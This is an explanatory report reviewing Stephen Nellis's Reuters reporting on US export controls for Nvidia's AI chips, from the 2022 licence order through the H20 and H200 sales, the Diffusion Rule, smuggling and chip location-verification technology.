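# Stephen Nellis's Reuters reporting on Nvidia, AI chips and export controls

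## Stephen Nellis and the 2022 order that stopped Nvidia's top chips going to China

Stephen Nellis is a technology journalist in San Francisco who covers computer chips for Reuters. Since August 2022, much of his reporting has been about the US government's attempt to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China, and how that policy affects Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of them.

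The policy matters well beyond the chip business because AI chips are one of the few physical things that someone could control to slow the development of AI, or track to learn who is building what. Software and data are easy to copy, but a chip has a manufacturer and a shipping address. Fortune's *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs* put the price of an AI chip at over $30,000 in April 2026, and the leading laboratories still cannot buy enough. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called dividing them up inside the company "pain and suffering". A government that controls the supply therefore has some say over who builds large AI models. Yet the US government first restricted Nvidia's AI chips in private, and the public learned of it from a company's notice to investors and from reporters who called around for more details.

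After attending the University of Missouri's journalism school, Nellis spent seven years at the Pacific Coast Business Times in Santa Barbara. According to an old staff profile at The Information, he covered the biotech company Amgen there and won prizes for reporting on bank failures and wildfires. The Information, a subscription technology news site, hired him in 2014, and he wrote about Salesforce, Microsoft and Amazon for two years. He joined Reuters in November 2016 and covered Apple and semiconductors for five years, including US efforts to keep extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, away from Chinese chipmakers. Roush (2022) reported on 1 February 2022, in *The Information hires Nellis to cover semiconductors and hardware*, that The Information had hired him back.

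That second spell lasted seven months at most. The Information's outdated profile page still presents Nellis as its own reporter and lists an article about Apple's lawsuit against the start-up Rivos, which Apple filed at the end of April 2022. A Reuters credit line shows Nellis reporting from San Francisco by 31 August, so the return to Reuters came between those dates. The South African site TechCentral ran a Nellis preview of Apple's developer conference, *What's coming at Apple's big developer keynote*, on 6 June, which suggests an early return if, as seems likely, the site took the piece from Reuters. The latest firm evidence of Nellis's current post is a credit line of 25 February 2026 on the Nvidia earnings story by Bajwa, Kachwala and colleagues (2026), *Nvidia forecasts upbeat quarterly sales as AI boosts chip demand*, which again places Nellis with Reuters in San Francisco.

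Nellis has no known public statement of a personal view on AI risk, or on whether the export controls are a good idea.

### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to multiply and add large grids of numbers very fast. Such grids make up most of an AI model. In training, the chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce the errors. In inference, they run the finished model to answer users. The same chips can do both, but training is the job that ties up thousands of them at once.

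A rough calculation shows why. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, and Nvidia's A100 chip has an advertised peak of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. One A100 would need 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years. A thousand would need less than twelve days if none ever stood idle. In practice they do, because the chips share the work and must exchange results after each round of adjustments before the next can begin, so slow connections keep them waiting. This is why US officials were interested in chip-to-chip speed, the rate at which one chip passes data to another, as well as raw computing power. In April 2025, Nellis and Freifeld again reported concern about this speed in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, this time that the fast connections of a later Nvidia chip, the H20, suited it to supercomputers.

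Under an export licence requirement, a company needs the government's permission to ship a product to a given place or buyer. This is less strict on paper than a ban, but the government may refuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and decides on the applications. The Congressional Research Service notes that US law forbids BIS to charge a fee for this.

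BIS can apply such a requirement to a buyer or to a product. Its Entity List names foreign organisations that US suppliers may not freely sell to, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2022) counted roughly 600 Chinese names on it that September. The order to Nvidia instead covered sales of particular chips to any buyer in China, universities as well as arms makers.

BIS usually introduces a control of this sort by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an informed letter, which imposes a licence requirement directly on one company. *Trade Matters* (2022), written by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler for its clients, explains that Section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations allows BIS to send one when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach a military user in China, Russia or four other countries. BIS rarely sends these letters, and only the company receives them,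 so outsiders depend on the company to disclose them.

### The order of August 2022

On 24 August 2022 Nvidia gave investors its sales forecast for the coming quarter. Two days later the US government told the company about a new licence requirement, effective immediately. Nvidia disclosed the requirement on the evening of 31 August in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator.

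Mejia's *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* quotes the filing at length. The order covered the A100, which was then on sale, the H100, the flagship due to succeed it, and any larger system containing either chip. It applied to exports to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia, where Nvidia had no customers. Exports of technology to support or develop these products would also need a licence, so Nvidia warned that the order could interfere with finishing the H100 and, as Converge Digest reported, that it might have to move some operations out of China.

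In *U.S. officials order Nvidia to halt sales of top AI chips* (2022), Nellis and Jane Lanhee Lee, a Reuters colleague in San Francisco, presented the order as a matter of power between states. They called it a "major escalation" and set it against the tension over Taiwan, where contractors make the chips that Nvidia designs. They also recalled the Trump administration's 2020 restriction on chip sales to the Chinese company Huawei. The comparison is fair but limited, because the Huawei measure targeted one buyer, while the new order barred sales of a class of product to a whole country.

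Officials told Nvidia, which told the press, that the order would address the risk of the chips going to a "military end use" or "military end user". Both terms come from the regulation behind BIS's letters, and officials can invoke them without showing that any Chinese army unit has the chips. Nellis and Lee cited no such case. They wrote that a military could use AI, for example, to search satellite images for weapons or bases and to filter intercepted messages, and noted that the same techniques are used to tag photos on a phone.

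They wrote that Nvidia "had booked" $400 million in sales of the affected chips to China for the quarter, and could lose those sales if customers would not accept other Nvidia products instead. In the wording that Converge Digest reproduced, Nvidia said its August forecast included approximately $400 million in "potential sales" to China. That is looser than "booked", which suggests orders in hand. Fortune (2022) wrote of a possible loss of "up to" $400 million, which is the safer reading.

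Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told Reuters that the disclosure implied about 10% of Nvidia's data-centre sales came from China, and that the hit was probably "manageable". That would put data-centre sales at about $4 billion a quarter. China's actual share may have been higher, since the $400 million covered only the restricted products. Nvidia's shares fell 6.6% in after-hours trading that evening. Nvidia later reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the third quarter of its fiscal 2027, a pace at which it takes in $400 million about every eight hours.

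A Commerce Department spokesperson told Reuters that the department was "not in a position to outline specific policy changes at this time" but was reviewing its China policies to keep advanced technology "out of the wrong hands". On Thursday, 1 September, China's foreign ministry accused the United States of attempting a "tech blockade", and its commerce ministry said that the United States was abusing export controls and that such actions would undermine global supply chains. CnEVPost's *China voices opposition to US export restrictions on Nvidia GPU chips* (2022) reported the replies in more detail. The commerce ministry also demanded fair treatment for companies of all countries, and Wang Wenbin, the foreign ministry's spokesman, described the order as an attempt to hold back developing countries and a breach of market rules. Neither ministry addressed the military rationale in the remarks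 the two outlets reported.

### From a filing to a finished story

Nellis's name was not on the first version, a one-sentence alert by Eva Mathews in Bengaluru titled *Nvidia says U.S. has imposed new license requirement for future exports*. A Michigan radio station's website posted it at 5:17 p.m. on 31 August. The alert did not mention any chip, sum of money or reason for the requirement. It was enough for Mejia to credit Reuters with reporting the news first, although Reuters did so by being the quickest to read a public document, not through a secret source.

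Reuters followed up by telephone. About an hour and a half after the alert, Nellis (2022) reported in *AMD says U.S. told it to stop shipping top AI chip* that a spokesman for Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), Nvidia's main rival, said US officials had also stopped its MI250 chip going to China. This was the most informative detail Reuters added to the filing that evening. Nvidia could speak only for itself, and AMD's reply made clear that the government was restricting a type of chip and had not singled out one firm.

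By 09:06 GMT on 1 September, roughly twelve hours after the alert, Reuters had a full story with the replies from Commerce, Beijing and Rasgon. The byline named Nellis and Lee. The credit line at the end named seven reporters in Bengaluru, San Francisco, New York, Washington and Beijing, with help from the rest of the Beijing newsroom, and three editors. This spread of cities is practical because reporters in Bengaluru can watch for US company announcements through their own night, and reporters in Beijing can attend a ministry briefing while it is night in California. But readers can't tell from a credit line who made which call. The AMD statement can be traced to Nellis only because the short story that first carried it credits no other reporter.

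Reuters updated the story in place. Mayer Brown's footnote to it gives the headline about officials ordering Nvidia to halt sales, but the web address still contains the words of Mathews's milder headline about a licence requirement. The earlier headline is closer to the law, while the later one describes the effect, because Nvidia had to stop shipping until it obtained a licence. Reuters sometimes marks its changes, as in the 2025 story by Nellis and Freifeld, which opens with a note that it adds comments from the Commerce Department and AMD.

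Other outlets reprint wire stories like this one whole. The Irish site BreakingNews.ie ran it as *US orders tech firm to halt sales of artificial intelligence chips*, with Nellis and Lee's byline and nearly every word unchanged. Such reprints add no evidence beyond the original report. Axios' *U.S. restricts chip sales to China* (2022) is better confirmation because it quotes the filing directly and agrees with Reuters on the substance.

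Nellis and Lee's Reuters story left out that the order also covered Russia, which Axios and Fortune both reported. Its quotation from Nvidia's filing about military users stops at "in China", where the original sentence continues "and Russia". The Russian restriction didn't affect Nvidia's business because the company had no customers there, but someone who read only the Reuters story would have thought the order applied only to China.

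### What Commerce would not say

Nellis and Lee accurately reported that the Commerce Department would not disclose its criteria for deciding which chips needed a licence. This was the largest gap in the story, because without the criteria nobody outside the government could tell whether another company's chip, or Nvidia's next design, would be legal to ship. The reporters also could not establish how many companies had received letters or how BIS would treat applications. Nvidia said it planned to apply for exemptions, and it soon got some relief. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* added in an update that the government would let the company keep using its Hong Kong facility until 1 September 2023. The H100 reached the market despite the warning.

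Nellis and Lee cited no source for their prediction that, without American chips, Chinese organisations "will be unable to cost-effectively carry out" advanced computing for image and speech recognition. They assumed a complete cut-off, but the order stopped only the most advanced chips, and they reported in the same story that Nvidia hoped to sell its Chinese customers other products.

In its filing, Nvidia partly answered the question that Commerce had refused to answer, but Reuters did not report this. Nvidia wrote that, besides the A100 and H100, the requirement would cover any future Nvidia chip whose peak performance and chip-to-chip speed both reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100". A chip as powerful as the A100 could therefore escape the requirement if its connections were slow enough. This was clear from the filing on 31 August, although the exact thresholds appeared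 only in October 2022, when BIS published a general rule.

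## Nvidia's sales to China, from the A800 to the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, on 7 October 2022, and the part about AI chips took effect two weeks later. The rule set numerical thresholds for what Nvidia's August filing had called "roughly equivalent to the A100". A chip needed a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and scored at least 4,800 for computing power. BIS would presume that most applications should be denied, so the rule worked much like a ban on chips that met both conditions.

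The computing score is the chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Chips run faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the multiplication offsets this, so 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both score 4,800. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, for a score of 4,992, and its chip-to-chip speed is exactly 600 gigabytes per second. As under the August order, Nvidia could avoid the requirement just by slowing a chip's connections.

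### The A800 and the H800

Nvidia was doing this within a month. Lee (2022) broke the story alone, without a credit for Nellis, in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*. Chinese computer sellers were advertising a chip called the A800, and a distributor's website listed its chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia confirmed the chip and said customers could not reprogram it to exceed the limit. This mattered legally because the rule also covered any chip "programmable" to reach 600 gigabytes per second, so a software lock that buyers could undo would not have been enough.

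Nvidia told Lee that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. If that means the calendar quarter, production began before BIS published the rule, and Nvidia had probably learned enough from the August letter to design around the rule.

Nellis and Lee (2023), in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, reported in March that Nvidia had followed the A800 with the H800, a version of the H100 for China. The cloud businesses of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it. Nvidia would not explain how the two H-series chips differed, but one unnamed industry source in China told Reuters that the H800 "mainly" cut the chip-to-chip speed to about half. The word "mainly" leaves open the possibility of other changes, although the rule required only a cut in speed.

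### What the slower connections cost

In the May 2023 Reuters article *China's AI industry barely slowed by US chip export rules*, Nellis, Lee and Josh Ye, a colleague in Hong Kong, looked at how much this handicap mattered. They had seen a specification sheet that gave the H800 a chip-to-chip speed of 400 gigabytes per second, against 900 for the H100, which is also the figure Nvidia advertises.

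Naveen Rao, chief executive of the AI start-up MosaicML, estimated that the difference would slow a system by 10% to 30%. If cost rises in proportion to time, a $10 million training run would then cost $11 million to $13 million. An unnamed industry source said that if a chip took twice as long, a company would have to spend $20 million rather than $10 million to train a model, which Alibaba or Baidu could afford, but nobody in the story showed that the H800 was that slow.

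The headline was a forecast, since Nvidia had not yet started shipping H800s in large numbers. Tencent expected the chip to cut the training time of its largest model from 11 days to four, but compared with its existing systems rather than with the H100. Rao's company specialised in running AI on limited hardware, so he had a commercial reason to think software could solve the problem.

He turned out to be right. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek had trained it on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours, or eight weeks, and by a rough calculation the training took ten times as many operations as GPT-3. The engineers had the chips exchange data while calculating, and they avoided a common way of splitting each layer of a model across several chips, which needs very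 fast connections. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Even if the H800 slowed the work by 30%, the delay accounted for only about $1.3 million of that cost. The true slowdown is unknown, because nobody trained the same model on H100s for comparison.

Cade Daniel, an engineer at the software start-up Anyscale, made another argument in the May story that has held up poorly. He thought the speed limit would matter less because the industry no longer expected models to keep getting bigger. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, although it uses only 37 billion of them for each word, while GPT-3 has 175 billion. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, predicted in the same story that the handicap would grow quickly because training requirements were doubling every six to 12 months.

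The story also misdescribed half of the rule. Nellis, Lee and Ye wrote that it capped a chip's ability to calculate "extremely precise numbers", which matters little for AI. The computing score actually covers numbers of any precision, and exporters must use whichever format scores highest. BIS introduced a separate restriction on supercomputers at the same time, in which precision does matter, and the reporters or their sources seem to have confused the two. A reader could have concluded that the rule didn't limit the kind of computing AI uses. Nellis and Lee had described the test correctly in March, and Nellis did so again in October in a factbox (a short explainer published beside a news story).

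### The October 2023 rule and the H20

By then the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that the slower chips were good enough to train AI models, writing in its revised rule that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". *Biden cuts China off from more Nvidia chips* (Alper, Freifeld and Nellis, 2023) reported the change on 17 October, along with Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's promise to update the rules "at least annually".

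The revision removed the condition on chip-to-chip speed, so a chip with a score of 4,800 now needed a licence however slow its connections were. This applied to the A800 and the H800. BIS told one commenter in the same document that it was keeping the speed measure, but the final legal text has no such condition for these chips. *Factbox-How the US will cut off China from more AI chips* (Nellis, 2023) was therefore right that officials would look at computing power alone.

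The computing score, renamed total processing performance, got a stricter definition. It counts multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third as two operations, as manufacturers do in their advertising. It excludes the higher speeds that manufacturers quote for grids of numbers made up partly of zeros, which chips can skip.

BIS also added performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Nellis explained it using chiplets, small pieces of silicon that a manufacturer joins into one chip. A Chinese firm might import chiplets that were legal individually and secretly assemble them into an illegal chip. BIS was also concerned about a simpler workaround, buying a larger number of small chips and using them together. Small chips have low scores, but modern ones still have a high performance density.

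For data-centre chips, the limits worked like this:

- A chip needed a licence if it scored 4,800 or more, or if it scored 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92.
- A less powerful chip could go to China if the seller notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. This applied to scores from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, and to scores of 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2.
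- Anything below these limits could go freely, unless another rule covered the buyer or the use.

The new rule treats a chip with 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign. BIS addressed the warning to factories making such a chip for a company based in China or another embargoed country, to help them recognise an order for a restricted design. Nellis was less exact, writing that exporters should consider the warning sign when deciding whether they needed a licence to ship to China.

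Nvidia responded with the H20. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*, it performs 296 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and 148 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Both figures give a score of 2,368, which is 32 below the level at which the density limit falls from 3.2 to 1.6. The silicon measures 814 square millimetres, so the density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. This is under the 3.2 limit, so the H20 needed neither a licence nor a notification.

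The H20's performance density is low because Nvidia used the same large piece of silicon as for the H100 but left only 78 of its 144 processing blocks working. The rule counts the whole area, including the disabled blocks. If the chip had the same performance score but an area of less than 740 square millimetres, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS.

The table applies both versions of the rule to Nvidia's chips. The scores use Nvidia's advertised peak rates and assume that the A800 and H800 kept the full computing power of the originals, as Alper and colleagues reported.

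| Chip | Computing score | Density | Chip-to-chip speed (GB/s) | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

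Nvidia could give the H20 the same fast connections as the H100 because the export test no longer included connection speed. Eighteen months later, the US government restricted the H20 because of those connections.

### The $5.5 billion charge

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence for China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. As in 2022, the public learned of the requirement from a company filing. In a 15 April story to which Utkarsh Shetti also contributed reporting, Nellis and Freifeld wrote that Nvidia would take $5.5 billion in charges. The charges covered H20s in stock and supplies that Nvidia had committed to buy, not future sales. Nvidia eventually booked only $4.5 billion because it could reuse some of the materials.

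Nellis and Freifeld explained that China wanted the H20 because, though slow at training, it is competitive at inference. Chinese companies had been ordering more of them to run DeepSeek's low-cost models. Inference depends heavily on memory speed, because a chip must read through much of the model to produce each word. A model of 70 billion numbers, stored in one byte each, takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads four terabytes a second, so it gets through the model in 17.5 milliseconds. The H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia, so it needs 14.6 milliseconds. That makes the H200 only 20% faster at this step, despite a computing score nearly seven times as high. The H200's lead grows when the chips serve many users at once, because they then do more arithmetic each time they read the model. Neither version of the chip test measured memory speed.

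The official reason for the restriction was the risk that Chinese buyers would use H20s in a supercomputer. The supercomputer rule dates from 2022 and concerns what a buyer builds, so it can apply to a chip that is otherwise legal to sell. According to a legal summary on JD Supra, the rule defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 petaflops (100,000 trillion operations a second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (a cube about 35 feet on each side).

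The H20 performs only one trillion 64-bit operations a second, so a buyer would need 100,000 chips to reach the 64-bit limit. It performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,550 chips would reach the 32-bit limit. A large technology company could easily own that many.

Nellis and Freifeld quoted the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that Tencent had "very likely" broken this restriction with H20s and that DeepSeek had probably done so with the system that trained V3. They attributed the claim properly but did not test it, and the part about DeepSeek is doubtful. If the H800 handles ordinary 32-bit numbers at the H200's rate of 67 trillion operations a second, 2,048 H800s would reach about 137 petaflops, well short of the 200-petaflop limit. The system would exceed the limit only if more chips shared the site, or if the count included a faster, less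 precise mode that Nvidia offers for AI.

### From a security risk to a trade deal

In July 2025 the government changed its mind. Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell H20s to China again and that officials had promised it licences. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told Reuters, in a story that Malay Mail reprinted. The magnets contain rare earths, a group of metals used in phones, weapons and electric cars. China dominates the supply and had been restricting exports. Malay Mail's copy names no reporter, so it doesn't show whether Nellis worked on the story.

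Lutnick's explanation is hard to reconcile with the one from April, because a supply of magnets does not reduce any danger from H20s in a Chinese supercomputer. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, called the reversal "dangerously inconsistent" with the administration's earlier position, and the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, also objected. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies thought the reversal's effect would depend on the number of chips, and that a million H20s could significantly narrow the US lead in AI. By computing score, a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100s, though for inference they would match a larger number.

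In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores more than three times the licensing limit. BIS could allow this without raising the limit, and from January 2026 it judged H200 applications one by one, subject to security conditions. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the chips, which had to pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government could collect a 25% import tariff. Because US law forbids BIS to charge for a licence, the tariff gave the government another way to take a share of the sales.

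Then China held up the sales. Reuters' sources said Chinese customs agents had been told not to let H200s in, according to HotHardware's *China Allegedy Issues De Facto Ban On NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Imports*. In late February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the department had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that no chips had shipped. Deliveries had begun by July, when another official told Congress that China had received "very few", according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Starts H200 AI Chip Shipments to China*.

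On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed chips from the H200 family to China. Colette Kress, interim chief executive since Jensen Huang's resignation the week before, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October. That was about 2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter. She gave no reason for the halt and did not indicate whether it was permanent. The Express Tribune's copy of Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) credits the agency and no individual reporter, so this story can't be attributed to Nellis either.

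China's resistance is probably part of the explanation. Earlier that month, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Reuters identified them as H200s and reported that several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Kress's $2.4 billion sales figure cannot include most of the stockpile, because that would be only $4,000 per chip, and an AI chip sells for more than $30,000. At $30,000 each, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $18 billion. Reuters did not report who owned them.

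## AI chips sold outside China: the Diffusion Rule, smuggling and location checks

In August 2023 Nvidia disclosed that the controls were spreading beyond the countries they targeted. It told investors in a filing dated 28 August that some A100s and H100s now needed a licence for "certain customers and other regions, including some countries in the Middle East". Nellis and Max Cherney reported the change that week in *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD*. One unnamed source told them that AMD had received a similar informed letter.

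Nvidia did not name the countries, and the reporters wrote that they could not yet tell what risk the Middle East posed. They reported that Nvidia made 13.9% of its $13.5 billion in quarterly sales outside the United States, China and Taiwan, so the Middle East could have accounted for at most $1.9 billion. They also repeated, almost word for word, the unsourced 2022 prediction that Chinese organisations would be unable to do advanced computing cost-effectively, although by then Nvidia had been selling the A800 to China for months.

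The Commerce Department did not reply in time for the story but later said that the government "has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East", according to Al-Monitor, a news site covering the region. Nellis and Cherney had reported a licence requirement rather than a block, so both accounts could be true.

### Why a control on China spreads

A Chinese company can use restricted chips that Nvidia never shipped to China. A dealer in Dubai or Singapore might buy the chips legally and then send them to China, which is called diversion. The Chinese company might set up a subsidiary in Malaysia to buy the chips and run them there. Or it might rent time on someone else's chips over the internet.

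Renting is the hardest to stop with export law, which mostly concerns goods that cross a border. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, Associated Press). His bill to cover remote access has passed the House.

The October 2023 rule required licences for exports to dozens more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to address resale. It also covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Neither measure limited how many chips could go to the rest of the world. The Biden administration tried to set such a limit in its last week.

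### The Diffusion Rule

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 divided countries into three groups, which Goldman (2025) described for Fortune in *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips*. The United States and 18 close allies, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no restrictions. China, Russia and other countries already under controls stayed under them. Everyone else, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel, faced a cap on chip imports, which a government could raise by making an agreement with Washington.

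The rule set the basic cap at 790 million units of total processing performance per country through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the cap was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. That is about 24 times as many chips as DeepSeek used to train V3, but far fewer than the largest American data centres hold. Trusted companies could apply for separate, larger allowances. Each buyer could also order up to 26.9 million units a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, and these orders did not count towards the cap. A smuggler might have been able to exploit this exemption by ordering through several front companies.

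The administration wanted the Diffusion Rule to stop China from getting advanced AI technology through other countries. Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" and a "sweeping overreach" that would do nothing for US security. Other critics feared that foreign competitors would fill the gap and catch up with American chipmakers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. Both objections are about the drawbacks of limiting sales to everyone, and neither includes another way to stop legally sold chips from reaching China.

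The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. BIS complained that the rule burdened industry, according to *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent. It also complained of damage to relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks. The same day, BIS issued three guidance documents that, among other things, gave sellers more responsibility for spotting hidden Chinese ownership.

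BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to formally rescind and replace it later. In June 2026, over a year later, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS had not issued a replacement. The rule therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, which caused problems that few people seem to have foreseen.

Only one story with Nellis's byline is known to discuss the Diffusion Rule. Published on 15 May 2025, it is mainly about a bill in Congress. It also reports that the Trump administration had rescinded the rule without announcing a replacement, and that Trump had spent the week announcing deals to send AI chips to the Middle East.

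### Foster's bill to track chips

Ten days before that story, Nellis and Cherney (2025) reported in *Exclusive-US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* that Representative Bill Foster was preparing a bill to verify where AI chips were after their sale. Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is a former particle physicist who has designed chips.

Foster wanted the Commerce Department to write two sets of rules within six months. One would require chips to report whether they were where their licence allowed. The other would stop unlicensed chips from starting up, which Foster acknowledged would be harder to build. Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them, and it declined to comment to Reuters. But independent experts told Reuters that the technology to track chips was readily available, and two sources with direct knowledge said Google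 already tracked its own AI chips this way. Google did not respond to Reuters.

The reporters had weaker evidence about the extent of smuggling. Foster referred to credible reports of large-scale smuggling, but some were not public, so readers could not check them. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis said DeepSeek had used chips prohibited for sale to China. But the H800s that DeepSeek says it used for V3 were legal to sell there until late 2023, so the later ban does not show that anyone smuggled them. The reporters also mentioned a fraud case in Singapore over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. They described the three accused as Chinese nationals, although two were Singaporean.

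Lawmakers introduced the bill as the Chip Security Act on 15 May. The copy of Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) on Foster's website has no byline, but a Wisconsin radio station's copy credits Nellis alone. Reuters corrected the story, which had mixed up the sponsors. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill, and Foster was a co-lead. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, had introduced a similar bill the week before.

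### Finding a chip by timing its replies

Nellis and Cherney explained that a secure server measures how long a chip's signal takes to arrive, and that no signal travels faster than light. The delay therefore sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. If a reply comes back after *t* milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 300 × *t* kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 150 × *t* kilometres of the server.

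Suppose a company in Singapore has a licence for its chips, and a trusted server in the city sends one of them a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, so no other machine can answer in its place, and the reply arrives four milliseconds after the number was sent. Light can travel at most 600 km each way in that time, so the chip must be within 600 km of the server. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so the chip is not in China. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so the limit for a signal sent by cable is about 400 km.

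A slow reply is much less useful for locating a chip. A reply that takes 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, a range that includes both Singapore and Beijing, and an indirect cable route or a busy network could easily cause the delay. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies but cannot make it seem closer, unless someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a machine near the server. Checks are also harder near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a server there could rule out China only for replies that took under a millisecond.

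Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Nellis and Cherney that the method would give a general, country-level location. He thought this would still help BIS, which has "no idea" which exported chips to investigate first. Timing could separate the chips that had almost certainly not moved from those that deserved a closer look. The method would not help with chips that are owned by subsidiaries or rented out, because a chip in Malaysia passes the test whoever owns or uses it.

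### Nvidia's software and China's suspicions

By December 2025 Nvidia had built similar location verification technology. Reuters credited Nellis in San Francisco and Michael Martina in Washington on the first version of the story, *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). They relied on unnamed sources, an unnamed Nvidia official and a company statement about software for monitoring a "GPU fleet" (GPUs are the type of chip Nvidia makes). Nvidia confirmed the location feature the next day, according to the updated version, *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025).

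The software times messages between a chip and Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to offer it first for Blackwell, its newest generation of chips at the time. In its own announcement, Nvidia described it as a way for data centres to monitor temperature, power use and performance. Customers would choose whether to install it. Smugglers presumably would not, so its value against smuggling depends on how many honest buyers install it. If nearly all of them did, investigators could concentrate on the chips that never connected to Nvidia's servers.

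Nvidia had a commercial reason to keep the software optional. In late July 2025, China had accused it of putting "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technology in its chips, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*. Nvidia denied having any backdoors, and China's cybersecurity regulator called the company in for questioning. The reporting contains no evidence that the chips had these features, but American lawmakers had been calling for tracking for months, and Foster wanted something close to remote shutdown. In December, Nvidia tried to reassure both sides by saying that it would publish the software's code for outsiders to inspect, that its servers could only read data from the chips, and that there was "no kill switch".

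The company has been less clear about whether it could meet a legal requirement. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". This is only Foster's account, since Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine, but the software Nvidia demonstrated in 2025 makes it easy to believe.

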